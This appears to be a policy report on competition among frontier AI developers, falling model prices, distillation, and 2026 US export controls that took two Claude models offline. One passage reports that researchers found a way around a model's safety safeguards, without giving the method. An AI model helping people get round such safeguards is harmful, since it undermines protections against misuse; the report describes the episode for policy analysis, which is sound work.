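No firm has gained the monopoly that Vipra and Korinek feared in 2023, and the lead still passes from one firm to another. Their point about rising costs has proved more accurate. The successful entrants had a very rich owner, a giant parent company, cloud partners or, in China, a strategy of following closely behind the leaders.

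### How followers keep up

Reaching any given level of AI ability gets cheaper over time, which helps firms that trail the leader. Better training methods halve the cost every eight months, according to an Epoch AI estimate that Goldstein and Salib cite. Chip performance per dollar also improves by about 49 percent a year. If both trends hold and the gains are independent, the cost falls about fourfold a year. A follower could then match a $1 billion model a year later for about $240 million, roughly one-fifteenth of the $3.5 billion the leader would by then be spending on its next model.

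Followers can also come fairly close to the leader's ability with a fraction of its budget, because each further improvement takes a much larger increase in compute than the one before. Goldstein and Salib infer that leaders can charge monopoly prices only for tasks that no open-weight model can yet do. But most of the money may be in those tasks. OpenAI and Anthropic earn far more than China's leading firms, even though the best Chinese models are only months behind.

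A follower can also train its model on a stronger rival model's answers to many thousands of questions, a technique called distillation. This gives it worked solutions that it doesn't have to discover itself. The leader can ban suspicious accounts or hide its model's reasoning, but its customers still need to see the answers. It is hard to judge from outside how much distillation has helped followers, because few developers would disclose using it.

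Newcomers used to learn more from published research. Before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, most AI labs shared their findings about model design quite freely, and Google published the design behind today's language models in 2017. Competition has since ended much of that openness at the leading American companies. Open-weight developers now do more of the publishing. DeepSeek, for example, released a technical report on its V3 model. A newcomer can start from such work, but will learn little from it about the leaders' most recent discoveries.

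### Will AI-run research widen the lead?

Korinek and Vipra describe an "intelligence feedback loop" that could outweigh all of this. A company with better internal models does research faster, which gives it even better models. If further progress does not become difficult too quickly, the leading company's lead keeps growing.

Their example in 2024 was that AI produced more than a quarter of Google's new code. In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26 percent of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. METR, which tests AI models, measures progress by the length of the tasks a model can complete with a 50 percent success rate, based on how long they take skilled humans. It reported in November that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months on its largely software tasks.

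Neither figure measures how much faster the research goes. Anthropic's relies on ratings by its own models, and the wait for chips to run experiments may still be as long when Claude leads a project. METR's tasks are tidier than most research, and in January METR (2026) was already running short of tasks hard enough for the newest models. Epoch AI tried six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on real work from its staff, and none met the standard it expects of an employee (*Our latest work*). These doubts concern the size of the speedup more than its direction, since both figures are rising fast.

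Faster research widens the lead only if the leader gains more speed than its rivals. Suppose AI doubles the leader's pace of research and raises a follower's by half. After a year, the gap has grown by six months of progress at the old pace. If the follower can buy the same model and has enough chips for its experiments, its pace also doubles and the leader gains no advantage in speed. The lead therefore depends more on access to the strongest unreleased models, and the compute to use them, than on AI assistance in general.

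So far, public evidence does not show one company pulling away. The top three still trade places, and the best open-weight models are only months behind. But public rankings leave out unreleased models, so a widening gap could show up late. Such a gap would also limit what an ally gets from hosted access, because a subscription helps the ally's researchers keep pace only while the leading companies sell models about as good as the ones they use themselves.

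## Effects on prices, entry and innovation

Although few firms can build frontier models, the price of a given level of AI ability has so far fallen sharply every year, and the best models rarely lead for more than a few months before a better one appears. Competition economists worry more about what the leading companies can do to businesses that depend on them, which price data barely show.

### How fast prices are falling

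Suppliers charge businesses by the token, which is a word or part of a word. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) collected prices and usage for several hundred models from OpenRouter's web pages and matched them to test scores from Artificial Analysis. They compared the results with records of business customers' usage on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Two of the four authors work at Microsoft and a third works partly at Amazon, and both companies sell access to models. Others can check the OpenRouter data, though, because the pages are public.

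They found that the lowest price of a model as good as GPT-4 fell about a thousandfold in two years. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, written for Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye (2026) calculated the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games such as chess, and found that it fell about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, an OpenAI model could score 75 percent on a PhD-level science exam for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, another OpenAI model did as well for 0.04 cents a question.

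The price index in the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets* shows a much slower fall. Adjusted for quality, language model prices dropped by nearly 80 percent between January 2024 and April 2026, or by about half each year.

| Measure | Source | Approximate change per year |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest price of a GPT-4-level model | Demirer and colleagues | 32-fold fall |
| Lowest cost of reaching a set test score | Roodman and Bye | 13-fold fall |
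| Quality-adjusted index of language model prices | OECD | 2-fold fall |
| Average price paid per token during 2025 | Demirer and colleagues | Little change |

The estimates differ widely, mostly because they measure different things. The first two track the price of the cheapest model that meets a given standard, so a single low-priced release can change them a lot. The OECD's index combines many models, including expensive ones. The average price paid hardly changes because customers keep moving to better models as the old ones get cheap.

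A hospital satisfied with discharge letters of 2024 quality can now have AI draft them for a tiny fraction of the 2024 price. If it hands whole tasks to AI agents instead, its bill may well rise because, as the OECD points out, agents use far more tokens per task. Test scores are also an imperfect guide to the cost of useful work, since the hospital still pays staff to check the letters.

A monopolist whose costs collapsed might also cut prices to sell more, so falling prices alone don't prove that competition is strong. The timing of the falls is better evidence. Right after a model first reaches a given score, the cost of reaching it falls at a rate of 75-fold a year, but two years later the rate is only 4.7-fold. Roodman and Bye suggest that the first company to get there can charge a premium briefly, until rivals catch up. According to *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026), competition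 overtook technology as the main force behind price cuts in May 2024. Du's concentration index fell from 4,558 to 2,086 in three years, or from the equivalent of about two equal suppliers to about five, but it is still above the US threshold for high concentration.

### Who can enter, and where

The number of developers with models on OpenRouter roughly doubled during 2025, from 43 to 85, according to Demirer and colleagues. But only ten offered closed models, and that number did not change after April. The number of companies that run other developers' open-weight models for customers grew faster, from 27 to 90, since entry is easier for companies that don't have to pay for training.

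These hosting companies compete on price, and more than 20 of them sell some of the same models. Weighted by usage, about 10.5 percent of open-weight prices changed in a typical week of the study, compared with 0.9 percent of closed ones. Closed suppliers mostly compete by offering a better model for the same price. For example, Anthropic launched Claude 4 Sonnet at almost exactly the price of Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

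At the same test score, closed models cost about seven times as much as open-weight ones, yet they still had about 75 percent of OpenRouter's usage in December 2025. Either the tests miss something customers value, or customers distrust open-weight models for other reasons, such as privacy or weak support. The study's evidence is not enough to tell which. Open-weight models have gained a lot of ground since, as the Chinese developers' share in July 2026 suggests.

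The leaders changed quickly in 2025. Anthropic, Google and xAI each held first place on OpenRouter at some point that year. The ten most-used models in December accounted for about 60 percent of all usage, and none of them had existed in February.

Customers with one particular task, though, have less choice than the totals suggest. The concentration index was between 3,000 and 5,000 for programming, health and marketing, and approached 8,000 for translation. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out, almost all its users came from the previous Claude, while Google's and OpenAI's models lost very few. This comparison has no control group, but it suggests that many programmers saw no close substitute for Claude, even on a platform built for switching between models.

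Few businesses split their work between suppliers. About half of Azure's business customers used a single model in mid-2025, and most of the others put more than 90 percent of their usage into one. Demirer and colleagues think the second model was usually an experiment. An ally whose companies behave this way has little practice in using the alternatives available to it.

### Where the profits go

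If models keep getting cheaper, the profits may end up elsewhere in the supply chain. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, looks for evidence of this shift in two falls in share prices that followed Chinese model releases. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 at about one twenty-seventh of the price of OpenAI's comparable model. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026. Running the whole Artificial Analysis index on K3 cost only 29 percent less than on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and more than three times as much as on some slightly weaker models.

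| Share price or index | After DeepSeek R1 (January 24–27, 2025) | After Kimi K3 (July 15–17, 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet, Google's parent | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| MiniMax | no figure | −17.1% |
| Zhipu | no figure | −35.1% |

The broad market fell by the same amount both times, but different companies took the biggest losses. Taboga, an economist at the Bank of Italy, interprets the first fall as a reaction to news about costs. If DeepSeek could train a leading model so cheaply, the world might need fewer chips. Kimi K3 showed that one more company could sell a near-frontier model at roughly the going rate, which was worst for companies with little else to sell. Alibaba also builds models, but it has a cloud business and millions of customers for other products, and its shares hardly moved.

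Customers buy a service, and the weights are only one part of it. They also pay for the software around the model, enough chips to get quick answers, and a contract that makes someone responsible when things go wrong. A developer that publishes its weights does not give away these other parts. Within days of releasing K3, Moonshot had to stop taking new subscribers because it did not have enough chips to serve them all.

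Events after R1 fit this account fairly well. Nvidia's quarterly revenue rose from $44 billion to $82 billion in the year to April 2026, so cheap models did not reduce the demand for chips. Between January 2025 and July 2026, the share of OpenRouter usage going to closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI fell from 64 to 23 percent, but total use of these models grew nearly fortyfold.

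The share prices are weak evidence. Both periods were in earnings season, and the second also overlapped with a wider fall in chip stocks and renewed fighting between the United States and Iran. Taboga acknowledges making no attempt to separate these effects. A simpler explanation for Zhipu's fall is that K3 replaced its model as the best open-weight model, and its share price, very high for its revenue, depended almost entirely on expectations. Customers also do not always stay for the service. The startup Lindy reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars.

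The OECD expects countries that build no frontier models to gain productivity from AI but capture only a small part of the profits. A free Chinese or American model lowers their companies' bills, but if those companies run it on a foreign cloud with foreign chips, much of what they still pay goes abroad.

### How a supplier could shut out rivals

The assets that protect a supplier's profits can also be used against competitors, even while prices fall. The best-documented case involves Windsurf, which made a popular coding assistant that ran on Claude. In mid-2025, after reports that OpenAI might buy Windsurf, Anthropic cut off its access to Claude. An Anthropic co-founder said it would be "odd" to sell Claude to a company that was joining a rival. Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026), in *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners*, treat the episode as a warning because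 Anthropic sells its own coding assistant, Claude Code. They expected a similar conflict of interest at Cursor, a coding company that lets users choose among many models, if Elon Musk's SpaceX acquired it.

In the Windsurf case, a supplier restricted a customer's access to its models, but the case doesn't show that programmers ended up with worse tools or higher bills. Any larger harm would come from people not founding startups because they fear the same treatment, and that is almost impossible to measure.

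A supplier can also hurt its customers without meaning to. For example, Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence* (2026) reports that hundreds of applications faced costly rewrites when OpenAI changed how software connects to GPT-3.5.

Bundling influences consumers more than it does startups. Google has built Gemini into its search engine, Gmail, Maps and YouTube, so a rival email assistant has to win over people who already have one. Those people may simply find the bundle convenient. The OECD lists bundling among the main risks to competition but describes no case in which it drove out an AI rival. It adds that fear of cyberattacks could push customers toward large companies that sell AI and security together.

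Selling below cost could also drive out rivals. Korinek and Vipra noted that prices in 2024 left almost nothing for research and training. Such pricing is common in young industries and usually legal. To find it illegal, American courts generally look for both a price below some measure of cost and a realistic chance of recovering the losses later through higher prices. AI companies could realistically recover them only at the frontier, because elsewhere hosting companies could undercut them with open-weight models.

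Investors' money probably explains only a small part of the fall in prices. Nils Lehr, commenting on the article by Roodman and Bye, suggested adding companies' losses back into the price and expected this to make the price curve much flatter. But if a supplier went from charging its full cost to charging a fifth of it, that change would lower the price by a factor of five, while the price of answering the science exam fell by a factor of more than 700.

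A developer could also keep its best model for itself or for favored customers. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 a few days after Kimi K3 appeared, and some commentators guessed that American companies keep finished models in reserve for such moments. Taboga considers this possible but finds no public evidence for it. Selling only to selected buyers is an established practice, usually for security reasons. The OECD is concerned that, whatever the reason, this practice could give large cloud, security and financial companies a lasting advantage over smaller competitors.

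### What regulators have done

Officials have focused most on cloud companies that fund AI developers. In January 2024 the FTC, one of the two US antitrust agencies, began studying Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The three cloud companies had invested more than $20 billion in total, and each was also developing its own AI models.

The staff report came out a year later. FTC staff found that the cloud companies had "consultation, control, and exclusivity rights" over their partners to varying degrees, according to *FTC flags potential antitrust risks in big tech, AI partnerships* (2025). They also found that the cloud companies could see sensitive technical and business information that other companies might not get. For instance, a cloud company might learn how much computing its partner's next model needs and plan its own model accordingly.

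Lina Khan, who then chaired the FTC, said in the agency's press release that such partnerships can lock companies in and deprive startups of key inputs. The Lexington Institute's *FTC Investigates AI Collusion* replied that the report contained no disturbing findings. Both views are defensible, since the FTC staff described what the contracts make possible and did not accuse anyone of breaking the law. OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft looked the most exclusive, but it is a weaker example of lock-in now that OpenAI has made deals with other cloud providers.

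Britain's Competition and Markets Authority reviewed the same three partnerships and decided in 2024 and 2025 that none qualified for a merger investigation. It remained concerned about the market as a whole. The OECD cites the authority's warning, in a 2024 report on AI models, that competition can erode gradually as companies gain control of key inputs.

The European Commission decided not to extend the EU's Digital Markets Act to generative AI services, Ramzanali and Wheeler report. The act looks suited to these problems because it bars the largest online platforms from favoring their own services, tying products together or discriminating between business users. Without it, a startup in Paris that loses access to an American model would mostly have to rely on general competition law. It would have to prove that its supplier is dominant, which is hard when the leading company changes every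 few weeks.

### The case for neutrality rules, and against

Ramzanali and Wheeler want lawmakers to treat leading AI models as essential infrastructure, as earlier laws treated railroads and telephone networks. Suppliers could still build their own applications, but they could not discriminate unjustly in price, speed or quality, cut off a customer for competing with them, or use customers' data to copy their products. The argument is strongest for startups, which can't afford to train a frontier model and may have built their whole product around someone else's.

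One objection is that the comparison with railroads understates the number of alternatives. A town usually had one railroad, while a coding startup can choose between several strong models and switch in days or weeks if it has planned for it. On this view, competition is already solving the problem the rules are meant to address. The evidence on switching is mixed and does not clearly support either side.

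Suppliers also have legitimate reasons to refuse customers. In February 2026 Anthropic accused Moonshot, DeepSeek and MiniMax of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities. The companies dispute the accusation or have not addressed it. A supplier might need to act within hours against customers it suspects of such copying or of planning cyberattacks, and a rule that made it justify every refusal would slow it down. Lawmakers could write exceptions for both cases, but a supplier could then claim that one applied in order to get rid of a competitor.

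Chip shortages also make discrimination hard to identify. A company with too few chips to serve everyone has to decide who waits, and giving its own application priority may be discrimination or just ordinary planning. A regulator would need detailed knowledge of the company's operations to tell the difference. Companies might also invest less in models if they had to share them with competitors on equal terms, though this objection seems weaker today given how fast revenue has grown.

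A narrower rule requiring suppliers to give paying customers a few months' notice before cutting them off for commercial reasons might provide much of the benefit. It would have given Windsurf time to move to another model, and officials would not have to decide what a fair price is. Neither this rule nor the broader one would protect an allied country from an order by Washington.

### When competitors agree to slow down

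Strong competition may lead companies to test new models less carefully as they race to release them, a drawback that price data don't capture. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that AI companies should cooperate more on safety and that fear of antitrust law may stop them. They could test each other's models, share accident reports, or agree to pause development if a model crosses a danger threshold.

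Testing a competitor's model carries less legal risk than agreeing to a pause. Such testing is much like ordinary joint research, which competition authorities often welcome, provided the companies don't also learn each other's prices and release dates. In an agreed pause, competitors jointly hold back a product. If carmakers agreed not to sell faster cars, officials would suspect a cartel, even if the carmakers said they were worried about road deaths.

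American courts have been skeptical of that kind of defense. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down a professional society's rule against engineers competing on price. The society argued that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings, but the Court did not accept that competition itself was the danger. AI companies could answer that they are limiting one hazardous step and will still compete in everything else, but no court has ruled on such an agreement.

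In 2024, the US antitrust agencies withdrew joint guidelines that for more than two decades had explained how competitors could work together and acknowledged that consumers may benefit. The same year, Anthropic asked regulators to clarify what safety cooperation the law allows. Felstead suggests new guidance and legislation modeled on existing protections for joint research and information sharing. Clearer rules could help even without changing what is legal, because a groundless fear of prosecution can deter companies from cooperating.

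On November 30, 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. According to The Next Web's report, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, the limits would rise over time, and companies would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. In competition terms, the leading sellers would agree not to offer a better product until they had met these conditions.

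Such a limit could push prices down or up, depending partly on who sets the conditions for moving past it. Prices could fall if followers caught up while the leaders waited, because customers would have more suppliers to choose from at the highest permitted level. But if proving that a model is safe cost hundreds of millions of dollars, or if the leaders wrote the test, only the leaders might be able to pass the next limit, and prices could rise.

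The companies could reduce their legal risk by asking a government to impose the limit, since each would then be obeying the law rather than following a private agreement. If they agreed among themselves instead, an American exemption would not protect them from the European Commission or the British authority. Allied governments would therefore have some say over a safety agreement between American companies, even without a frontier developer of their own.

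## How governments and firms decide who may use a model

Until 2026, the companies that built frontier models decided almost alone who could use them. They offered most models to anyone who accepted the terms and paid, and chose specific users for models they thought were too dangerous to offer that widely. The US government restricted exports of AI chips but had never enforced such a restriction on a model until June 12, 2026, when two Claude models went offline worldwide as a result. Since then, the White House has also influenced when new models come out and who gets them early, mostly through requests that companies are formally free to refuse.

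### The law behind an export order

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the Commerce Department power to restrict exports that could harm national security. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the rules. A company may need a license because the item is on a control list, or because of who will use it and for what. For example, a machine tool that a car factory can buy without a license may require one if the buyer makes missiles.

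If an American company shares controlled technology with a foreign engineer in its California office, US law treats that as a "deemed export" to the engineer's home country.

BIS first tried to control AI models through the list in January 2025, a week before President Biden left office. Its AI Diffusion Framework added to it the weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, roughly what 30,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips can do in three months. The rule exempted open-weight models.

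The framework also sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen close allies, including Britain, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and the Netherlands, could buy AI chips almost freely, and companies based there could usually receive controlled weights without a license. China, Russia and other countries under a US arms embargo could expect a refusal. Countries in the middle tier faced caps on chips and needed licenses for weights. Only ten of the EU's 27 members were in the top tier. Poland and Portugal, both NATO allies, were in the middle one.

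Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* advised companies to prepare for the framework because the firm expected the Trump administration to keep much of it. Instead, BIS withdrew it in May 2025, just before companies had to start complying, and the administration promised a replacement. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* listed possibilities ranging from stricter worldwide licensing without tiers to narrow controls on places where smugglers buy chips. The withdrawal removed the caps on the middle tier but also ended a formal rule that put eighteen allies ahead of other buyers.

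It also left BIS without a list entry for model weights. BIS could still use an "is informed" letter, which privately notifies a company that it now needs a license for a particular kind of transaction. The requirement takes effect immediately, without a published draft or public comments. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), BIS had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

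### From the June 2 order to the July 1 restoration

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which deals with models that are unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The order, published as the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), has the director of the National Security Agency use classified tests to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then let the government examine a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners", which they choose with officials.

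The 30 days come before anyone else gets early access, not just before public release. A foreign bank on the list of trusted partners could therefore start a month after the US government even if nobody objects. The order also calls for agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities in the United States get access to cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate, but it does not mention allies.

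The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order does not define a covered frontier model, and that a voluntary system has gaps if major developers decline to take part.

A week later, on June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small group of approved security teams. Both run on the same underlying model, but Fable has much stronger safeguards. If a user asks it for help with certain cybersecurity or biology tasks, an older model answers instead.

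On June 12, Anthropic received an "is informed" letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Accounts of what it required differ. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes an order to suspend all access by "any foreign national", including the company's own foreign employees. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls* describes a license requirement for exporting the models, moving them between foreign countries, or releasing them to a foreign person inside the United States.

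The two accounts are consistent, because the letter imposed a license requirement and a company without a license must stop. Anthropic took the requirement to cover people who only send prompts to the model, although lawyers dispute whether the law covers them.

The phrase "any foreign national" is slightly too broad, because the letter relied on a legal definition that excludes lawful permanent residents of the United States, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*. The definition also includes companies incorporated abroad. A French engineer could therefore have kept working on Fable with a green card, but not with a temporary work visa.

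That distinction also matters for estimating how such a letter would affect Anthropic's rivals. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) write in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* that up to 70 percent of technical staff at leading AI companies are foreign-born, and conclude that a ban like this locks out most of the companies' engineers. The number would be smaller, perhaps much smaller, because many foreign-born engineers are citizens or permanent residents.

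### Why a rule about foreigners shut out Americans

The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. An online account usually shows an email address, a payment card and a rough location, none of which proves citizenship. A British student in Boston is therefore hard to tell from an American one.

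Business customers are even harder to sort. A hospital might use one account to run a model in the software on every ward, so Anthropic could not tell which requests came from a nurse on a work visa. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5* warns that a company could commit a deemed export if its foreign staff use a controlled model indirectly, or if its systems automatically send requests to one. Anthropic might have asked business customers to certify who would use the models if it had had a few weeks' notice, but it had none and turned them off for everyone.

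The immediate cause was a report that researchers at Amazon, an Anthropic investor and supplier, had found a way around some of Fable's safeguards. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said the government had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Anthropic had refused. He said the flaw made a cyberweapon usable. Anthropic replied that the method exposed only minor weaknesses and that several older models could find the same ones.

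Outsiders must rely mostly on accounts from Anthropic and the government. Anthropic's is more detailed, and more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter urging Lutnick to lift the restrictions. But before the government relented, Anthropic also trained a new filter that it reports blocks the method in over 99 percent of cases. The government could have relented at that point whether the original danger was serious or it just needed a reason to back down.

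Mythos 5 became available again before Fable 5, the less dangerous model. In a letter dated June 26, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", according to Wingrove and Metz (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*. Fable 5 had extra safeguards, but it stayed unavailable because anyone could sign up for it. Officials evidently trusted a list of known users more than they trusted the safeguards.

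Those first users were all American organizations. Commerce lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable returned worldwide the next day, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Fable had been available for three days, then unavailable for nearly three weeks. Foreign members of Anthropic's security program had to wait longer for Mythos because Anthropic was still discussing their access with the government.

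Anthropic also promised the US government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, staff to help with testing, computing power for government research, and prompt reports of serious misuse. It made no similar promises to allied governments, although it hoped the arrangement could become a template for international cooperation.

### Is a prompt an export?

If the US government can treat every foreigner's prompt as an export, it can cut off hosted access to a model anywhere in the world. Rozenshtein distinguishes three things that export law might cover and reaches a different conclusion about each.

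| What counts as the export | Whom a control would stop | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | Anyone abroad who receives a copy, and foreign staff who handle them | Ordinary users never receive the weights |
| Particular dangerous answers | Foreign users who obtain those answers | It justifies a total ban only if filters cannot stop the answers |
| Any use of the hosted model | Every foreign user | Regulators have traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules |

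The case for controlling a model's weights is the simplest, because whoever has the weights has the technology. The case for controlling a model's answers rests on the export rules' broad definition of "technology", which includes information needed to develop or use a controlled item. Instructions for building a controlled hacking tool might meet that definition, while a hospital discharge letter would not.

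The *Harvard Law Review* essay questions whether access alone counts as a release. In a 2016 rule, BIS said that a foreigner's potential access to technology is not a release, because it reveals nothing. The essay also compares models with ordinary software. Under the deemed-export rule, a company may not show a foreigner controlled source code, which programmers can read. The rule does not cover the compiled version that a computer runs, even though a skilled person can sometimes reconstruct the source from it.

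Commerce could reply that foreign developers can copy a model's abilities through distillation, which requires only the model's answers. But that is a better argument for limiting bulk use than for banning a doctor in Lyon who has the model write a few letters a day.

The letter's stated basis is also odd. Commerce cited a rule about military intelligence agencies in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, but applied it to foreigners everywhere. The government's best reply is that the rule also covers the risk of diversion, in which a permitted buyer passes the item on to a forbidden one. That could explain strict checks on resellers, but not obviously why a Canadian hospital needed a license.

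A company called Legion Legaltech challenged the order in federal court in Washington on June 23. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, which may have made the case moot. Even if the order had a clear legal defect, a lawsuit would have given allied customers little immediate help, since Anthropic complied within hours and lawsuits take months. Congress could settle the legal question. In January, the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export law to foreigners who use controlled American technology over the internet.

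### Who chooses the trusted users

Companies restricted models they considered dangerous long before the government took an interest. In 2019, OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages and shared larger versions with selected partners first, because it feared that people would use the model for disinformation. Anthropic went further in April 2026 and kept Mythos from the public. By June, about 200 companies, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and Cisco, had access through Project Glasswing. OpenAI has a comparable program called Daybreak.

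These programs gave the companies broad discretion. RUSI asks who sets access levels, on what published criteria, and what an applicant can do after a refusal. It reports that some admitted security researchers did not understand what kind of access they had.

The government's role grew quickly after the June letter. On June 26, OpenAI announced that GPT-5.6 would go first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI had planned a general launch, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the change "bad news". According to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026), the company said this kind of process should not become the long-term default, but that cooperating was the best way to get the model to more people. The administration approved a broad launch about two weeks later.

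*The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026), citing CNBC, reported that by mid-July Anthropic and OpenAI needed government approval for the partners in Glasswing and Daybreak. The White House called participation voluntary, but CNBC's sources disagreed. CNBC's report relies on two unnamed people, but it is consistent with the June order, which provides for officials and developers to choose trusted partners together, and with the way Mythos came back.

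This means a hospital group in Germany needs approval from US officials as well as Anthropic. Anthropic might want the group in the program because the group's systems are a likely target, while the officials might prefer to serve American hospitals first. The group may never learn which of them turned it down.

The administration finished its voluntary framework for reviewing models in August but did not publish it. Technology companies had discussed it at the White House on August 4. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported that the framework would exempt cheaper open models. If that is still the plan, an ally could download such a model from an American developer without a federal review delaying its release.

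The secrecy favors large companies. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that most open-source developers had not seen the framework when a coalition of left- and right-wing groups asked for its publication in September. A developer that has read the rules can plan a release around them, while a startup that hasn't must guess whether they apply to it. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the document was still unpublished on September 10, and The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release information about it.

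Companies can still withhold a model without a government request. On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. The pause applies equally to American and French startups. But if restricted programs become the only way to use Anthropic's newest models, whoever approves the partner lists will matter more.

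### What allies have received

Britain has had the best access, but with little guarantee of keeping it. Its AI Security Institute, which the government set up in 2023, tests models before release and tells developers about flaws in time to fix them. It helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before the June launch. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities, but notes that it has no legal power to demand a model and depends on the companies' goodwill.

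In September, the White House wanted American agencies to review new models from OpenAI and Anthropic before the UK AI Security Institute tested them. Its reason was "because they're American companies" (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reported that Anthropic had declined to submit a model to the institute for the second time in a month.

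Reports differ on how much the White House asked for. A rule that American testers go first would only delay British testing. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), citing the Telegraph, describes a stricter request that companies not share new models with the institute at all before release. Under that request, the institute could not have reported flaws before the public, including attackers, could use the model.

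The administration dropped the request in October. American developers can now give Britain early access without defying the White House, though they are not required to. At least one has done so, as the institute published test results for a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 in December in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*.

The EU has legal power to demand access to models for testing, but RUSI finds companies reluctant to share with the EU's AI Office because it also regulates them. Britain's institute can't fine companies, which may be one reason they have been more open with it. A legal right to access protects an ally better in a dispute than voluntary access does, but testers also need the developer's engineers to answer their questions.

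European organizations have depended on the companies' programs for access to restricted models. Anthropic announced wider access to Mythos on June 2, the same day Trump signed the executive order. RUSI interpreted the announcement partly as an attempt to make amends with Europe. Ten days after the announcement, the export letter ended everyone's access. When Mythos became available again, American organizations got it first, and the EU's cybersecurity agency had to wait until September.

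The European Commission responded to the June letter by warning that the controls "should not be discriminatory". This was a modest demand because the letter already treated all foreign persons alike, including British intelligence analysts, Polish nurses and Russian hackers. It gave allies no preferential treatment, whereas the Diffusion Framework had favored eighteen of them.

### Is this a licensing system?

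The June order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Ten days later, Commerce imposed a license requirement on two models. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls this a stark contradiction.

Legally, they probably are not. The disclaimer covers only powers that might come from that section of the order, and another clause preserves agencies' existing powers. Commerce acted under export law. But a company deciding whether to volunteer a model for review will think about what happened to Anthropic, whichever statute was involved.

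Critics from different political camps argue that the government has in effect begun to license AI models. The liberal Center for American Progress argues that several steps together amount to a licensing system, though no single one created it. *What Should Be Done* (2026), published by the Foundation for American Innovation, says its author predicted, when Trump signed the order, that the voluntary program would really be involuntary preapproval. The withdrawal of Fable and the limits on GPT-5.6 followed within the month. Axios' *AI+ Government* described a "shadow AI policy" of interventions in individual companies without clear rules.

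The administration says companies take part by choice. OpenAI agreed to the limited launch and was never under an export order. A government that learns of a dangerous flaw may also need to act before Congress can write a law. The Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but it objects to a president having this power in secret and without court review, particularly while the administration is fighting Anthropic over military contracts.

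An article in Just Security argued that the courts would quickly block a mandatory system that had no basis in statute. But the courts can do so only if someone sues, and Anthropic negotiated instead. RUSI gives two reasons a company might negotiate. Anthropic had little bargaining power because the Pentagon had already declared it a supply-chain risk, and being a trusted partner of the government can help a company win contracts.

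China openly requires every AI service for its public to pass a security assessment and register with the internet regulator before launch, and more than 700 large models had registered by the end of 2025, according to Graylin and Rosenwasser. The American arrangement has no published application or general legal duty, but in the summer of 2026 OpenAI waited for official approval before launching a model, as companies do in China.

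"Licensing in practice" fairly describes how the government treated Anthropic and OpenAI in June and July. The evidence for the autumn is weaker. Google released four models in the seven weeks to November 18, so if officials were approving each release, they were not slowing Google down much. A secret framework can be strict for one developer and a formality for another, and outsiders would have trouble telling which.

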